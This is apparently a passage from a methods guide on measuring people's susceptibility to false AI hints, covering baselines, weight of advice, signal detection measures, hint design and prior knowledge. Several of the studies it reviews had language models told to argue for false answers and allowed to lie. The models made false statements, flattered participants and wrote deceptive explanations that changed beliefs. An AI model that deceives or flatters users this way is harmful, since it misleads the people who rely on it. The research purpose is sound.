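If giving a first answer makes people think, it should make the most difference to those who would otherwise have thought least. The procedure itself would then shrink the gap between people high and low in need for cognition, which makes it harder to test the elaboration likelihood model. A first answer also gives people something to defend. Such a study may therefore understate how often people accept AI answers in ordinary use, where many see the AI's answer before forming their own. It may also understate how much people differ in how often they accept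 them.

Asking people to rate their confidence can also change how well they perform. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review, describes an experiment in which giving confidence ratings improved puzzle-solving among people who already believed in their reasoning ability and worsened it among people who didn't. A study that used general knowledge questions found no such effect, which is mildly reassuring for a quiz. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* also cites evidence on both sides. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, traced the effect to the word "confident" and found that rewording the question removed it, so "How likely is it that your answer is right?" is probably safer.

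Researchers can reduce some of these effects by collecting all first answers in a separate round, well before showing any hints. A more thorough check is to ask only half the participants for a first answer and see whether the other half accept hints more often.

### People who get no hint

If participants don't answer before seeing a hint, researchers can still measure its influence by randomly choosing some of them to get no hint. Susceptibility is how much a false hint raises a person's chance of giving the hinted answer, compared with no hint on an equally hard question. If 20% of people say Mercury without a hint and 44% say it after a hint that points to Mercury, susceptibility is 24 percentage points. The 44% alone would overstate the hint's effect because it includes people who would have said Mercury anyway, and there are more such people when the wrong answer is tempting.

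In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong. When accuracy earned no money, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, while people without it answered 27.5% correctly, so the advice must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Without the no-hint group, the low score could have been attributed to the difficulty of the questions.

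People also said "I don't know" much less often when they had the AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36% of questions without it and 6% with it. Someone who goes from "I don't know" to the hinted answer has accepted the hint but has not abandoned an answer of their own. A study that offers a "don't know" option should therefore count these cases separately from those in which someone replaces one answer with another.

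Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that their design rules out this explanation because the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants, however, couldn't know that the questions had been picked to defeat the model. Several newer models often got all but the hardest question right, so a person used to a good assistant had some reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments show that the advice caused errors, but not that it was unreasonable to trust it.

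Studies should also assign hints at random. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events and let them request AI advice. People who doubted their own planning ability and trusted the AI's requested advice more often, and their plans followed the advice they received more closely. A study that counts only requested hints will therefore overrepresent the people most disposed to accept them. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues assigned the advice at random.

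Marcoccia and colleagues tested advice on request and automatic advice in separate experiments and found that both cut "don't know" answers by about the same amount. But when no money was at stake, people who could request advice did so on more than five of the six questions, so selection had little chance to affect the result. It could have a much larger effect in a quiz where people ask for help only occasionally.

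Comparison with a separate no-hint group shows the average effect of hints but cannot identify which individuals are susceptible. Identifying them requires each person to answer some questions with hints and some without, with a computer randomly choosing which questions get hints. The questions without hints show how often that person picks the wrong answers the hints would have named.

### Switches and a chance baseline

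Once we have recorded a person's first answer, we can count switches. A switch is a change to the hinted answer after seeing the hint, so it is possible only if the hint contradicts the first answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, accordingly define reliance as the probability that a person's final answer matches the AI's, given that the person's first answer did not. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts switches the same way and reports them in 42.9% of disagreements.

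Studies should include hints that agree with the participant's answer but leave them out of the count. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes an experiment with two-option decisions that showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. In a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed, so leaving out those trials saved time. Participants knew about this rule. The drawback is that they never see the assistant agree with them, which may make it seem less reliable than it is.

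People who answer the same question twice sometimes change their answers even without a hint. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) set the chance of switching at (1 − *c*)/2 for questions with two options, where *c* is initial confidence from 0 to 1. The chance falls from 50% for someone who is guessing to 30% at a confidence of 0.4 and zero for someone who is certain. With four options, the same reasoning gives a chance of (1 − *c*)/4 of switching to the particular option that was hinted.

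The formula assumes that zero means a pure guess. Some people will instead treat the scale as the probability of being right, and enter 50% when they are guessing between two options. The formula then gives a baseline of 25% when it should be 50%, which makes the hint look more influential than it was. Asking how likely the answer is to be right avoids this confusion, and the baseline for two options is then one minus the stated probability.

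The formula also assumes that an unsure person answers afresh the second time. Most people probably repeat their first answer, if only out of habit, which would make the baseline too high and the estimate of influence too low. A group that answers twice with no hint in between would show how often people actually change their answers without one.

### Hints about numbers

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards a hint. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

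weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (hint − first answer)

Suppose a player guesses that Jupiter's day lasts 20 hours, a false hint says 8, and the player settles on 16. The player has moved 4 of the 12 hours towards the hint, so the weight is 0.33 on a scale from zero (no change) to one (full adoption). Marcoccia and colleagues say that people in research on advice typically shift by about a third, and that they would usually do better to average their own estimate and the advice.

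*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio can be unstable when the hint is close to the first answer. If the player had started at 8.5 hours and ended at 9, the weight would be −1, which indicates strong rejection even though their first answer was close to the hint. The ratio is undefined when the first answer equals the hint. A few near-matches can dominate a person's average, so researchers should set a minimum distance between answer and hint before they collect the data.

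Different behaviour can also produce the same average. A mean weight of 0.33 could come from everyone moving a third of the way towards the hint, or from one person in three adopting it outright while the others ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore examines separately whether people change their answer and how far they move if they do. These could be quite different traits in a study of who is susceptible.

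A high weight can be reasonable. *Strategic Advice* describes the simplest model of how to combine two estimates, in which the weight equals *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is how precise a person thinks the AI's estimate is relative to their own. A weight of one third means they think the AI's estimate is half as precise as their own, which would be far too cautious for someone who knows nothing about planets.

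### Willingness to accept and discrimination

Counting only false hints ignores how people respond to true ones. A person who rejects every hint is never misled by false ones, but also gains nothing from true ones. We therefore need to measure people's general willingness to accept hints separately from their ability to tell true hints from false ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true hints | 90% | 60% |
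| Accepts false hints | 60% | 30% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Criterion | −0.77 | 0.14 |

User A accepts twice as many false hints as B, but the difference between the acceptance rates for true and false hints is 30 points for both. The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which researchers first used for tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice. In this model, hints vary in how plausible they seem to the user, true hints seem more plausible on average, and the user accepts any hint above some threshold of plausibility. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average plausibility of true hints and that of false hints, in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means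 that the user accepts hints readily.

If *H* is the share of true hints a user accepts and *F* the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a criterion of −0.77.

On this measure, A is the better judge of hints, despite the equal 30-point differences. A's threshold is so low that it accepts many hints of both kinds, which limits how large the difference can be. If A became as cautious as B, the model predicts that A would accept about 65% of true hints and 26% of false ones, a difference of 39 points. This assumes that plausibility follows two normal curves of equal width, which can't be checked from two percentages, so it is safest to report the simple difference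 as well.

d′ and the criterion also correspond to different parts of the elaboration likelihood model. Need for cognition should mainly raise d′, if true hints come with better reasons than false ones. Using the belief that AI is usually right as a cue should mainly lower the criterion. A raw count of accepted false hints combines these two effects, so it can't show which one is responsible.

Real data can look like pure movement of the criterion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that more detailed AI advice with explanations made people more likely to follow both correct advice (from 67.8% to 77.4%) and wrong advice (from 56.2% to 64.6%). Converting these overall rates gives a d′ of 0.31 before and 0.38 after, while the criterion fell from −0.31 to −0.56. The reported share of trials on which people either followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%,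 mostly because people followed more advice and the AI was usually right.

When each person sees only a few hints, some may accept every true one. Their *H* is then 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds half an acceptance to the count and one hint to the total. A person who accepts all of 5 true hints then scores 5.5/6, or 92%, and one who accepts all of 10 scores 10.5/11, or 95%. Because the corrected score depends on the number of hints, everyone in a study should see the same number of true hints and the same number of false hints.

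### When accepting is the right choice

Whether A or B gets more answers right depends on what share of the hints are true. Suppose each question has two options, so that whenever a hint contradicts the user, either the hint or the user is right. If 80% of these hints are true, A is right 80% of the time and B only 62%. If 20% are true, A is right 50% of the time and B 68%. They do equally well when half the hints are true. B is less susceptible in every case, but gets more answers wrong than A when most of the hints are true.

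If the two kinds of error are equally bad, A's criterion is the best one for A when about 69% of contradicting hints are true, and B's is the best one for B when about 47% are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. By that definition, we can't call A gullible without knowing how accurate the assistant is and how serious each kind of error is.

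The relevant figure is the assistant's accuracy when its hints contradict the user, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only about 62% of cases where it disagreed with the person. This second figure will tend to be lower for people who are better at the task, so they have good reason to set a stricter threshold for accepting hints.

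Even so, the people in these datasets were too reluctant to adopt the AI's answer. They adopted it in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63. They were right in roughly 52% of disagreements, but would have been right in 62% if they had always adopted the AI's answer. Most of these AIs were classifiers that gave a verdict or a probability, and people may treat a fluent written hint differently.

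Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and divide the shortfall into the loss from accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely and the loss from accepting the wrong ones. They applied this to an experiment on law-school admission questions by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

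## Choosing the hints and the assistant's track record

People can tell which of an AI's answers to follow only if something in those answers helps them. A researcher who writes the hints controls how much they help, and so partly decides who will look susceptible. Hints differ in whether the answer is true, how good the reasons are, how long, fluent and confident the text sounds, and whom it names as its source. A hint may also give only an answer, include a reason or open a conversation. When two of these features change together, either could explain a difference in acceptance.

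### Varying truth and quality separately

True hints tend to come with better arguments than false ones unless a researcher varies truth and argument quality separately. Jones and colleagues had a language model argue for true answers in some conversations and for false ones in others. The model used calculations and scientific principles more often when arguing for true answers. It made false statements in 94% of the conversations about false answers and 7% of those about true ones. A person who accepted true answers more often could have been responding to better arguments, to their own knowledge of the subject, or to both.

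One solution is to write four hints for every question:

| | Good reason | Poor reason |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Jupiter, because it spins once in about ten hours | Jupiter, because it is the largest of the planets |
| False answer | Saturn, because it spins once in about nine hours | Saturn, because it has the brightest rings of all |

Every hint has nine words, so length can't explain a difference between them. Both false hints name Saturn. Using the earlier Mercury hint as the poor one would have been a mistake, because Mercury may be a more tempting answer than Saturn whatever reason the hint gives. For each person and question, a computer randomly picks one of the four versions or no hint, so that everyone sees every kind during the quiz.

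Comparing the two columns shows how much a person responds to reasons, which the elaboration likelihood model predicts will differ between people high and low in need for cognition. Comparing the two hints in the "good reason" column shows whether a person can reject a well-argued falsehood, which depends mainly on what they know.

The quality of a reason may matter less when the answer is true. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI sometimes gave a correct answer with a flawed explanation. Most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the answer. Someone who already suspects that the answer is Jupiter may likewise forgive a poor reason for it.

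Some questions don't allow all four hints. Jones and colleagues asked when a jar of sourdough starter is half full if the starter doubles every day and fills the jar on day 10. Anyone can work out from the question that the answer is day 9, so there is no good reason for saying day 5. A careful reader could always find the fault in a false hint about a logic puzzle, but not always in one about a planet. Researchers who want to use all four hints should therefore mostly choose questions of fact. Only five of Jones and colleagues' 30 questions were about general facts, and the rest covered physics, probability and logic.

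### Testing the reasons on other people

Someone who knows the answer finds it hard to judge how a false reason looks to someone who doesn't, so it is better to pretest the hints on people who resemble the participants but won't take part in the study. These people should be told to think about the hints and given plenty of time to do so, as in Petty and Cacioppo's pretests.

Two questions about each hint are useful: how likely is the stated fact to be correct, and if it is correct, how strongly does it support the answer? They are more useful than asking how convincing the hint is, which would mix several things together. The false figure for Saturn's spin should score well on both questions, while the claim about Saturn's rings should score well on the first and badly on the second.

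People who know the answer is Jupiter will give a low rating to any argument for Saturn. Pretest participants should therefore answer the question before they see a hint, so that the researcher can analyze the ratings of those who didn't know the answer separately. Ratings may still miss some faults, as they seem to have done when Areni and Lutz asked people to rate arguments for the comprehensive exam, so it also helps to have participants list the objections that came to mind. The researcher can then keep only the questions where the good reason is clearly stronger than the poor one, by a similar margin for the true and the false answer.

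The pretest should also cover the questions without any hints. Jones and colleagues gave their 30 two-option questions to 90 students, who got 47% right on average. Accuracy ranged from 19% on a question about a canoe to 88% on one about a lottery. These figures measure how tempting each wrong answer was, but not how good the arguments were, because the model generated those during the conversations.

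### Deceptive explanations of news and trivia

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came close to separating truth from quality. In the experiment, 589 people judged news headlines and 610 judged trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each one and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Everyone received both honest verdicts and deceptive ones, which called a true statement false or a false one true.

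Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion to decide whether it was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation is true, the verdict must be true too. The Mercury hint would fail this test, because Mercury could move fastest around the Sun and still have a long day. Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. But the researchers judged validity themselves and didn't pretest the explanations on other people.

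The table shows the average ratings of news headlines that follow from their regression.

| | Honest verdict | Honest verdict with reason | Deceptive verdict | Deceptive verdict with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The verdict had a much larger effect than the reason. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with an honest one, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.25. For the trivia statements, which are more like quiz questions, the reasons made no significant difference, but a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points.

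Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be only because deceptive explanations contradicted people more often. Someone who already thinks a headline is false can't lower their rating much further when the AI agrees. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, confidence moved 53 points towards the advisor's answer when the advisor had disagreed with the participant, and 8 points away from it when the advisor had agreed. This is another reason to count only hints that contradict a person's first answer.

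Deceptive explanations were less effective on false headlines when their logic was invalid. Compared with honest explanations, they raised belief by 0.92 points when valid and by 0.57 when invalid (p = .02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or for trivia. Even the result for false headlines is uncertain, because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. There were only 28 headlines in all, with perhaps seven false ones in each group, so some of the apparent effect of logic may come from the headlines themselves. Writing both a valid and an invalid reason for the same answer would avoid this problem. It is also unclear which ratings were analysed. Danry and colleagues say they included only people who saw explanations, but the published regression lists all 11,780 headline ratings, including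 those from people who saw only verdicts.

Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines, but the result is weaker than that sounds. In their regression, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.18 points less than others after an honest explanation, and 0.05 points less after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations therefore reduced their advantage but did not make them believe false headlines more than others did. People also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, which may have affected the ratings, because a fluent explanation can make a reader feel well informed.

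Trust in AI had a clearer effect. People who trusted it more were more influenced by its deceptive verdicts, but this relationship was no stronger when the AI also gave reasons. This fits the idea that trust works as a cue. However, people answered the trust questionnaire at the end, and some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the AI many times. Scores on a short test of cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first response, made no detectable difference.

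### Detail, length and tone

A fluent hint usually sounds confident and often contains several facts. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied detail and confidence separately. They had 304 American adults judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, each before and after reading an AI's response. A response low in detail had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a detailed one had at least two of each. Every response came in a hedged version with words like "might", a plain version, and an assertive version with words like "undoubtedly". A language model wrote the hedged and assertive versions from the plain one, with instructions to keep the facts the same.

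Detail roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, and so did plain wording compared with hedged wording. Assertive wording did not significantly increase those odds. People's ratings moved towards the AI's position by 15.6 points on a 100-point scale with plain wording, 13.2 with assertive wording and 10.6 with hedged wording, so more confident wording is not always more persuasive. A study of other features should use plain wording throughout.

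The effect of detail is harder to interpret because detailed responses contained more evidence but were also longer and cited more sources. People could have been weighing the facts or just noticing how many there were. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short responses until they were as long as the detailed ones would help distinguish these two explanations.

Wu and colleagues' AI was also right about every factual claim, so the study can't show who accepts false hints. The researchers excluded 10 people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always right, this rule could remove people for resisting its advice. The exclusions hardly matter for an average over 304 people, but a study of individual differences should not exclude participants this way.

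Adding reasons does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of people following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share overriding wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice (p = .39). A study that measures only how often people accept true hints, with and without reasons, could easily mistake this general increase in acceptance for better judgement.

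### An assistant with a fixed track record

How people respond to a hint also depends on the hints they have seen before. In the 2024 quiz game, players' own choices affected the assistant's track record. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) avoided this by fixing the record in advance, with correct advice on four of every six tasks and misleading advice on the other two.

Jones and colleagues varied the track record at random in four experiments. Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those five again. For each conversation, the researchers assigned the model an answer and told it to persuade the participant. They allowed it to lie but told it not to change sides. They told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically.

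The first four conversations established the track record. Depending on the group, the advisor argued for the right answer in all of them, half of them or none. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants then adopted its answer.

They also kept constant how often the advisor agreed with the participant. Of the first four questions, the participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An advisor that was always right agreed with the first pair of answers and contradicted the second, while one that was always wrong did the reverse, so both agreed with the participant twice. Without this control, a reliable advisor would agree more often with knowledgeable people, who might then trust it just for agreeing with them.

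The table shows how often the AI advisor succeeded on the final question in three of the experiments. Experiment 3 had a more complicated design, so it has its own table below.

| Experiment | People who received advice | Final question | Feedback on correct answers | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | one they were unsure about | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
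| 2 | 128 students | one they were unsure about | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 4 (AI advisor) | 140 adults | one they were confident about | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In experiment 2, participants followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. They did so even though they rated the unreliable advisor as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Asking people how accurate an assistant was therefore can't replace measuring whether they accept its next hint.

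### Bare hints against conversations

Experiment 3 was a harder test of persuasion. The final question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the advisor, while others saw only a bare hint stating that the assigned answer was correct. After a conversation, 42% of students switched to that answer, compared with 17% after a bare hint and about 3% expected by chance. The next table breaks these figures down by track record and by whether students learned the correct answer after each question.

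| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint without feedback | 19% | 16% |

A track record made a large difference when students received feedback and no significant difference when they didn't. This held for bare hints too, so people don't need to talk to an assistant to learn how reliable it is. Whether the record matters more in conversation depends on the measure. The record made a difference of 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 for bare hints, but the odds rose about eightfold and fivefold, respectively. Jones and colleagues had planned to test the odds and found no significant difference between these two increases.

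The advantage of conversation has several possible explanations. The model gave reasons in conversations but not in bare hints, and no group read a reasoned hint without being able to reply. Argyle and colleagues found that interaction added little to a single political message, so the reasons may account for much of the gap. The model also complimented people in about a third of conversations across all the experiments, and those it complimented were more likely to agree with it. The source labels also differed. Students in conversations heard about "an advisor", while those who got bare hints heard about "an experimental AI assistant", which sounds less dependable. A clean comparison would add a reasoned-hint group that reads the same opening argument as the conversation group, and would use the same source label for all three groups.

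Bare hints have one advantage for testing the elaboration likelihood model, because they show how people respond when they have no reasons to examine. During the first four questions of experiment 3, students without feedback who disagreed with a bare hint accepted it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. People seem to have told true hints from false ones only when they had arguments to consider, although the difference was much smaller in their first conversation (65% for true hints and 59% for false ones).

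Besides changing the assistant's reputation, feedback showed students that two of their own confident answers had been wrong, which may have made them readier to give up another. This could partly explain why the reliable advisor persuaded 67% of students who got feedback but only 38% of those who didn't. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. That fits experiments 1 and 2, but success there was already near 90%, which left little room for a gain. On questions people feel sure about, learning that an assistant has been right may well increase its influence.

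A study of who accepts false hints should probably hold back feedback until the end. Otherwise the assistant's reputation will change between the first hint and later ones. Even without feedback, people's impressions of the assistant will differ, because knowledgeable people will notice more of its errors. Randomising the order of true and false hints at least keeps these impressions from correlating with particular questions.

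### Human advisors

In experiment 4, some of the adults played the advisor, and the AI was GPT-5 instead of the GPT-4.5 used in the first three experiments. On the final question, the AI won over about 71% of people and the human advisors about 49%. Jones and colleagues' main figures, 83% and 65%, include questions on which participants already agreed with the advisor. Being right four times out of four, rather than two out of four, raised the AI's success rate from 55% to 90% but the human advisors' only from 45% to 51%.

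The quality of the arguments may explain this. The typical human message was 56 characters long, against 237 for the AI, and human advisors made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for a true answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. The source label is a less likely explanation, because everyone read only that they had "an advisor", and 53% of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. But 94% of those with the AI recognised it, so leaving out the label does not hide the source of model-written text.

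### Checking what people received

A model does not always deliver the hint researchers assign it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model gave up its position in 4.0% of conversations, and 48% of those cases involved the sourdough question. When it had to argue for day 5, it gave in more than half the time. In 3.5% of conversations, it failed to argue for its assigned answer. One or both failures occurred in about 6.5% of conversations. Jones and colleagues found these failures by having another language model label every transcript, after checking its labels against those of two human coders on 140 conversations.

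These failures were concentrated in conversations about false answers, where the model gave up 8.0% of the time, compared with only one of 1,467 conversations about true answers. Some of participants' apparent resistance to false advice could therefore come from the model abandoning that advice. In conversations about false answers, the model also gave up more often when participants had disagreed with it from the start (11.0%) than when they had not (2.6%). A thoughtful person who argues back may therefore receive a weaker treatment than someone who accepts everything.

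Removing those conversations afterwards would not solve the problem, because it would remove some of the people who resisted best. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, and a second analysis should leave out the failed conversations. Finding troublesome questions in a pilot is better still. For experiment 4, Jones and colleagues dropped the six questions on which the model had given in most often, and GPT-5 then never gave in across 702 conversations. The change of model probably helped too, because GPT-4.5 had sometimes given in on the remaining questions.

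Written hints avoid most of these failures because a researcher can read every one before the study starts. Each hint should name only the assigned answer and give a reason that supports it. The researcher should also check the facts in the true hints. For example, GPT-5 generated arguments for the true answer that the Earth would be rougher than a billiard ball if it were the same size. These arguments repeatedly made Mount Everest several times too tall for that scale. A participant who noticed the error could have rejected a true answer for a good reason.

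A correct hint can fail if people misunderstand it. Wu and colleagues asked participants which side the AI had taken, and participants answered wrongly in 9.8% of trials. After misreading the AI, people moved against its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. Without that question, they would have seemed to reject advice they were trying to follow. Some of the AI's factual responses named a city or a date and left people to work out whether the claim was true. Hints that repeat the exact wording of an answer option should cause less confusion. Asking people which option the hint named, after they have given their final answer, would catch most of the remaining misreadings.

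## Measuring what people already know

Even a well-written false hint will seldom mislead someone who is certain of the right answer, so a study of susceptibility has to measure prior knowledge. Researchers have used at least four measures, which can give quite different results.

### Four measures of knowledge

The most direct measure is a person's first answer to the question. It shows whether they had the right answer, but not whether they knew it or guessed it. Suppose 60% of people get a two-option question right. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random, only 20% know it and another 40% guess correctly, so two out of three right answers are luck. This correction for guessing fails when the wrong answer is tempting. In the pretest by Jones and colleagues, only 19% of students got the canoe question right, which means that most of them believed something false rather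 than guessing.

Initial confidence helps separate knowledge from luck, because people who guess usually know they are guessing. But people can also be sure of a wrong answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had looked for questions that people tend to get wrong, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary quiz.

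A score on a test of the field, such as 20 other questions about planets, shows whether someone has the background to check a reason they haven't seen before, which is closest to what the elaboration likelihood model means by ability. It doesn't show whether they know the particular fact in question, and a short test can be mostly noise. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' scores on the 30 initial questions averaged 49% and ranged from 30% to 67%. If all 123 students had known equally much, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 9 points and a typical range of about 26% to 72%, so the actual scores are very weak evidence of which students knew more.

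The easiest way to measure what people already know is to ask them how expert they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) does this because it studies people's sense of their own competence, and it notes that the "experts" in its analysis need not have any professional expertise. Self-ratings can be a very weak measure of actual knowledge. Jones and colleagues asked people to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. People with higher ratings did answer more questions correctly in those fields, but the relationship was tiny: a one-unit increase in the rating would take someone from 50% right to just under 52%. Participants gave these ratings at the end, as in the study by Danry and colleagues, so a conversation that went badly could have lowered them.

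### Two users who treat hints alike

Suppose two users, Nora and Sam, take a quiz in which every false hint names an option they didn't choose. Both switch to the hinted answer 10% of the time when they know the right answer and 50% of the time when they don't. Nora knows 80% of the answers and Sam knows 30%. They accept false hints at these rates:

Nora: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Sam: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%

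Sam and Nora treat hints the same way. Sam accepts false hints more than twice as often as Nora only because Sam knows the answer less often.

The 20-point difference is real and useful for predicting which users will end up with wrong answers, but it is misleading as an explanation of why people accept hints. If Nora also scored higher on need for cognition, a researcher might conclude that thinking carefully had protected her. This could easily happen in a real study, because people who enjoy thinking may well know more on average.

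Comparing Nora and Sam only on questions they first answered correctly only partly controls for what they already know, because more of Sam's right answers are lucky guesses. Sam knows 30 answers out of 100 and, with four options per question, guesses another 17.5 correctly. Sam then switches on 10% of the known answers and 50% of the correct guesses, which makes 11.75 switches from 47.5 right answers, or about 25%. The table shows the same calculation for both users and for questions with two options.

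| Questions included | Nora switches | Sam switches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 18% | 38% | 20 points |
| First answer right, two options | 14% | 32% | 17 points |
| First answer right, four options | 12% | 25% | 12 points |
| Answer known | 10% | 10% | none |

When a question has two options, a false hint can contradict someone's first answer only if that answer was right. Counting switches to false hints on these questions therefore already limits the comparison to first answers that were right, and most of the difference remains.

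### Removing differences in knowledge

A researcher can get closer to the last row by matching people on confidence as well as on their first answer. If Sam and Nora both report being 50% sure when guessing and 95% sure when certain, comparing them at each level of confidence will show that they treat hints alike. This matching works less well if they use the scale differently, or if Sam is often sure for bad reasons.

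Matching also leaves much less data. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources and could revise their own. To measure resistance to wrong advice, the researchers counted only decisions in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. There were 48 of these among 736 decisions, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 (64.6%). That is a reasonable estimate for the group, but about one decision per physician is too few to show who is more susceptible. The physicians also didn't rate their confidence, so some of the 48 right answers may have been guesses.

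The physicians also changed a few answers for no apparent reason. They abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them when the model was wrong and six when the model agreed with them. Those six are about 1% of the cases in which the physician and the model were both right, so random changes explain very little of the switching.

Pretesting questions for difficulty lets a researcher make sure that questions with hints are as hard, on average, as those without. It can't make a question equally hard for everyone, since an astronomy student will find the planet question easy however hard it is on average. A researcher could choose facts so obscure that everyone, including Nora and Sam, has to guess, but such a study couldn't show how knowledge affects whether people accept hints.

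A better option is to choose the questions separately for each person, as Jones and colleagues did. In their third experiment, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so all students defended an answer they felt sure of, however much they knew. The choice of question mattered because, among students who got no feedback, the AI persuaded 89% in conversations about the answers they were least sure of, compared with 44% in conversations about right answers they were very sure of.

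The drawback is that people get different questions. Of the 420 students in the third experiment, 58 had a final question about whether there are more possible chess positions or atoms in the universe, and 47 had the sourdough question, on which the model often gave up its false answer. Some of these students may have looked resistant only because their question was hard to argue about. Choosing each person's highest confidence rating also tends to select ratings that were too high by chance. Those ratings would probably fall a little if people answered again, even without a hint, which is another reason to include a group that answers twice without one.

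### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Confidence could protect people from false hints because it reflects knowledge, or just because confident people are stubborn. These explanations imply different behavior from people who are confident but wrong. Jones and colleagues compared these people with those who were confident and right, using 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The table shows how often people in each group would adopt the AI's answer, according to their statistical model.

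| Initial confidence | Began right, AI argued for the wrong answer | Began wrong, AI argued for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

People who began with the right answer resisted much more when they were more confident (p < .001). Confidence made little difference among those who began with the wrong answer, and the small decline could be due to chance (p = .105). Arguing for the truth therefore gave the AI an advantage of about 17 points against someone who was 90% sure, and practically none against someone who was 50% sure.

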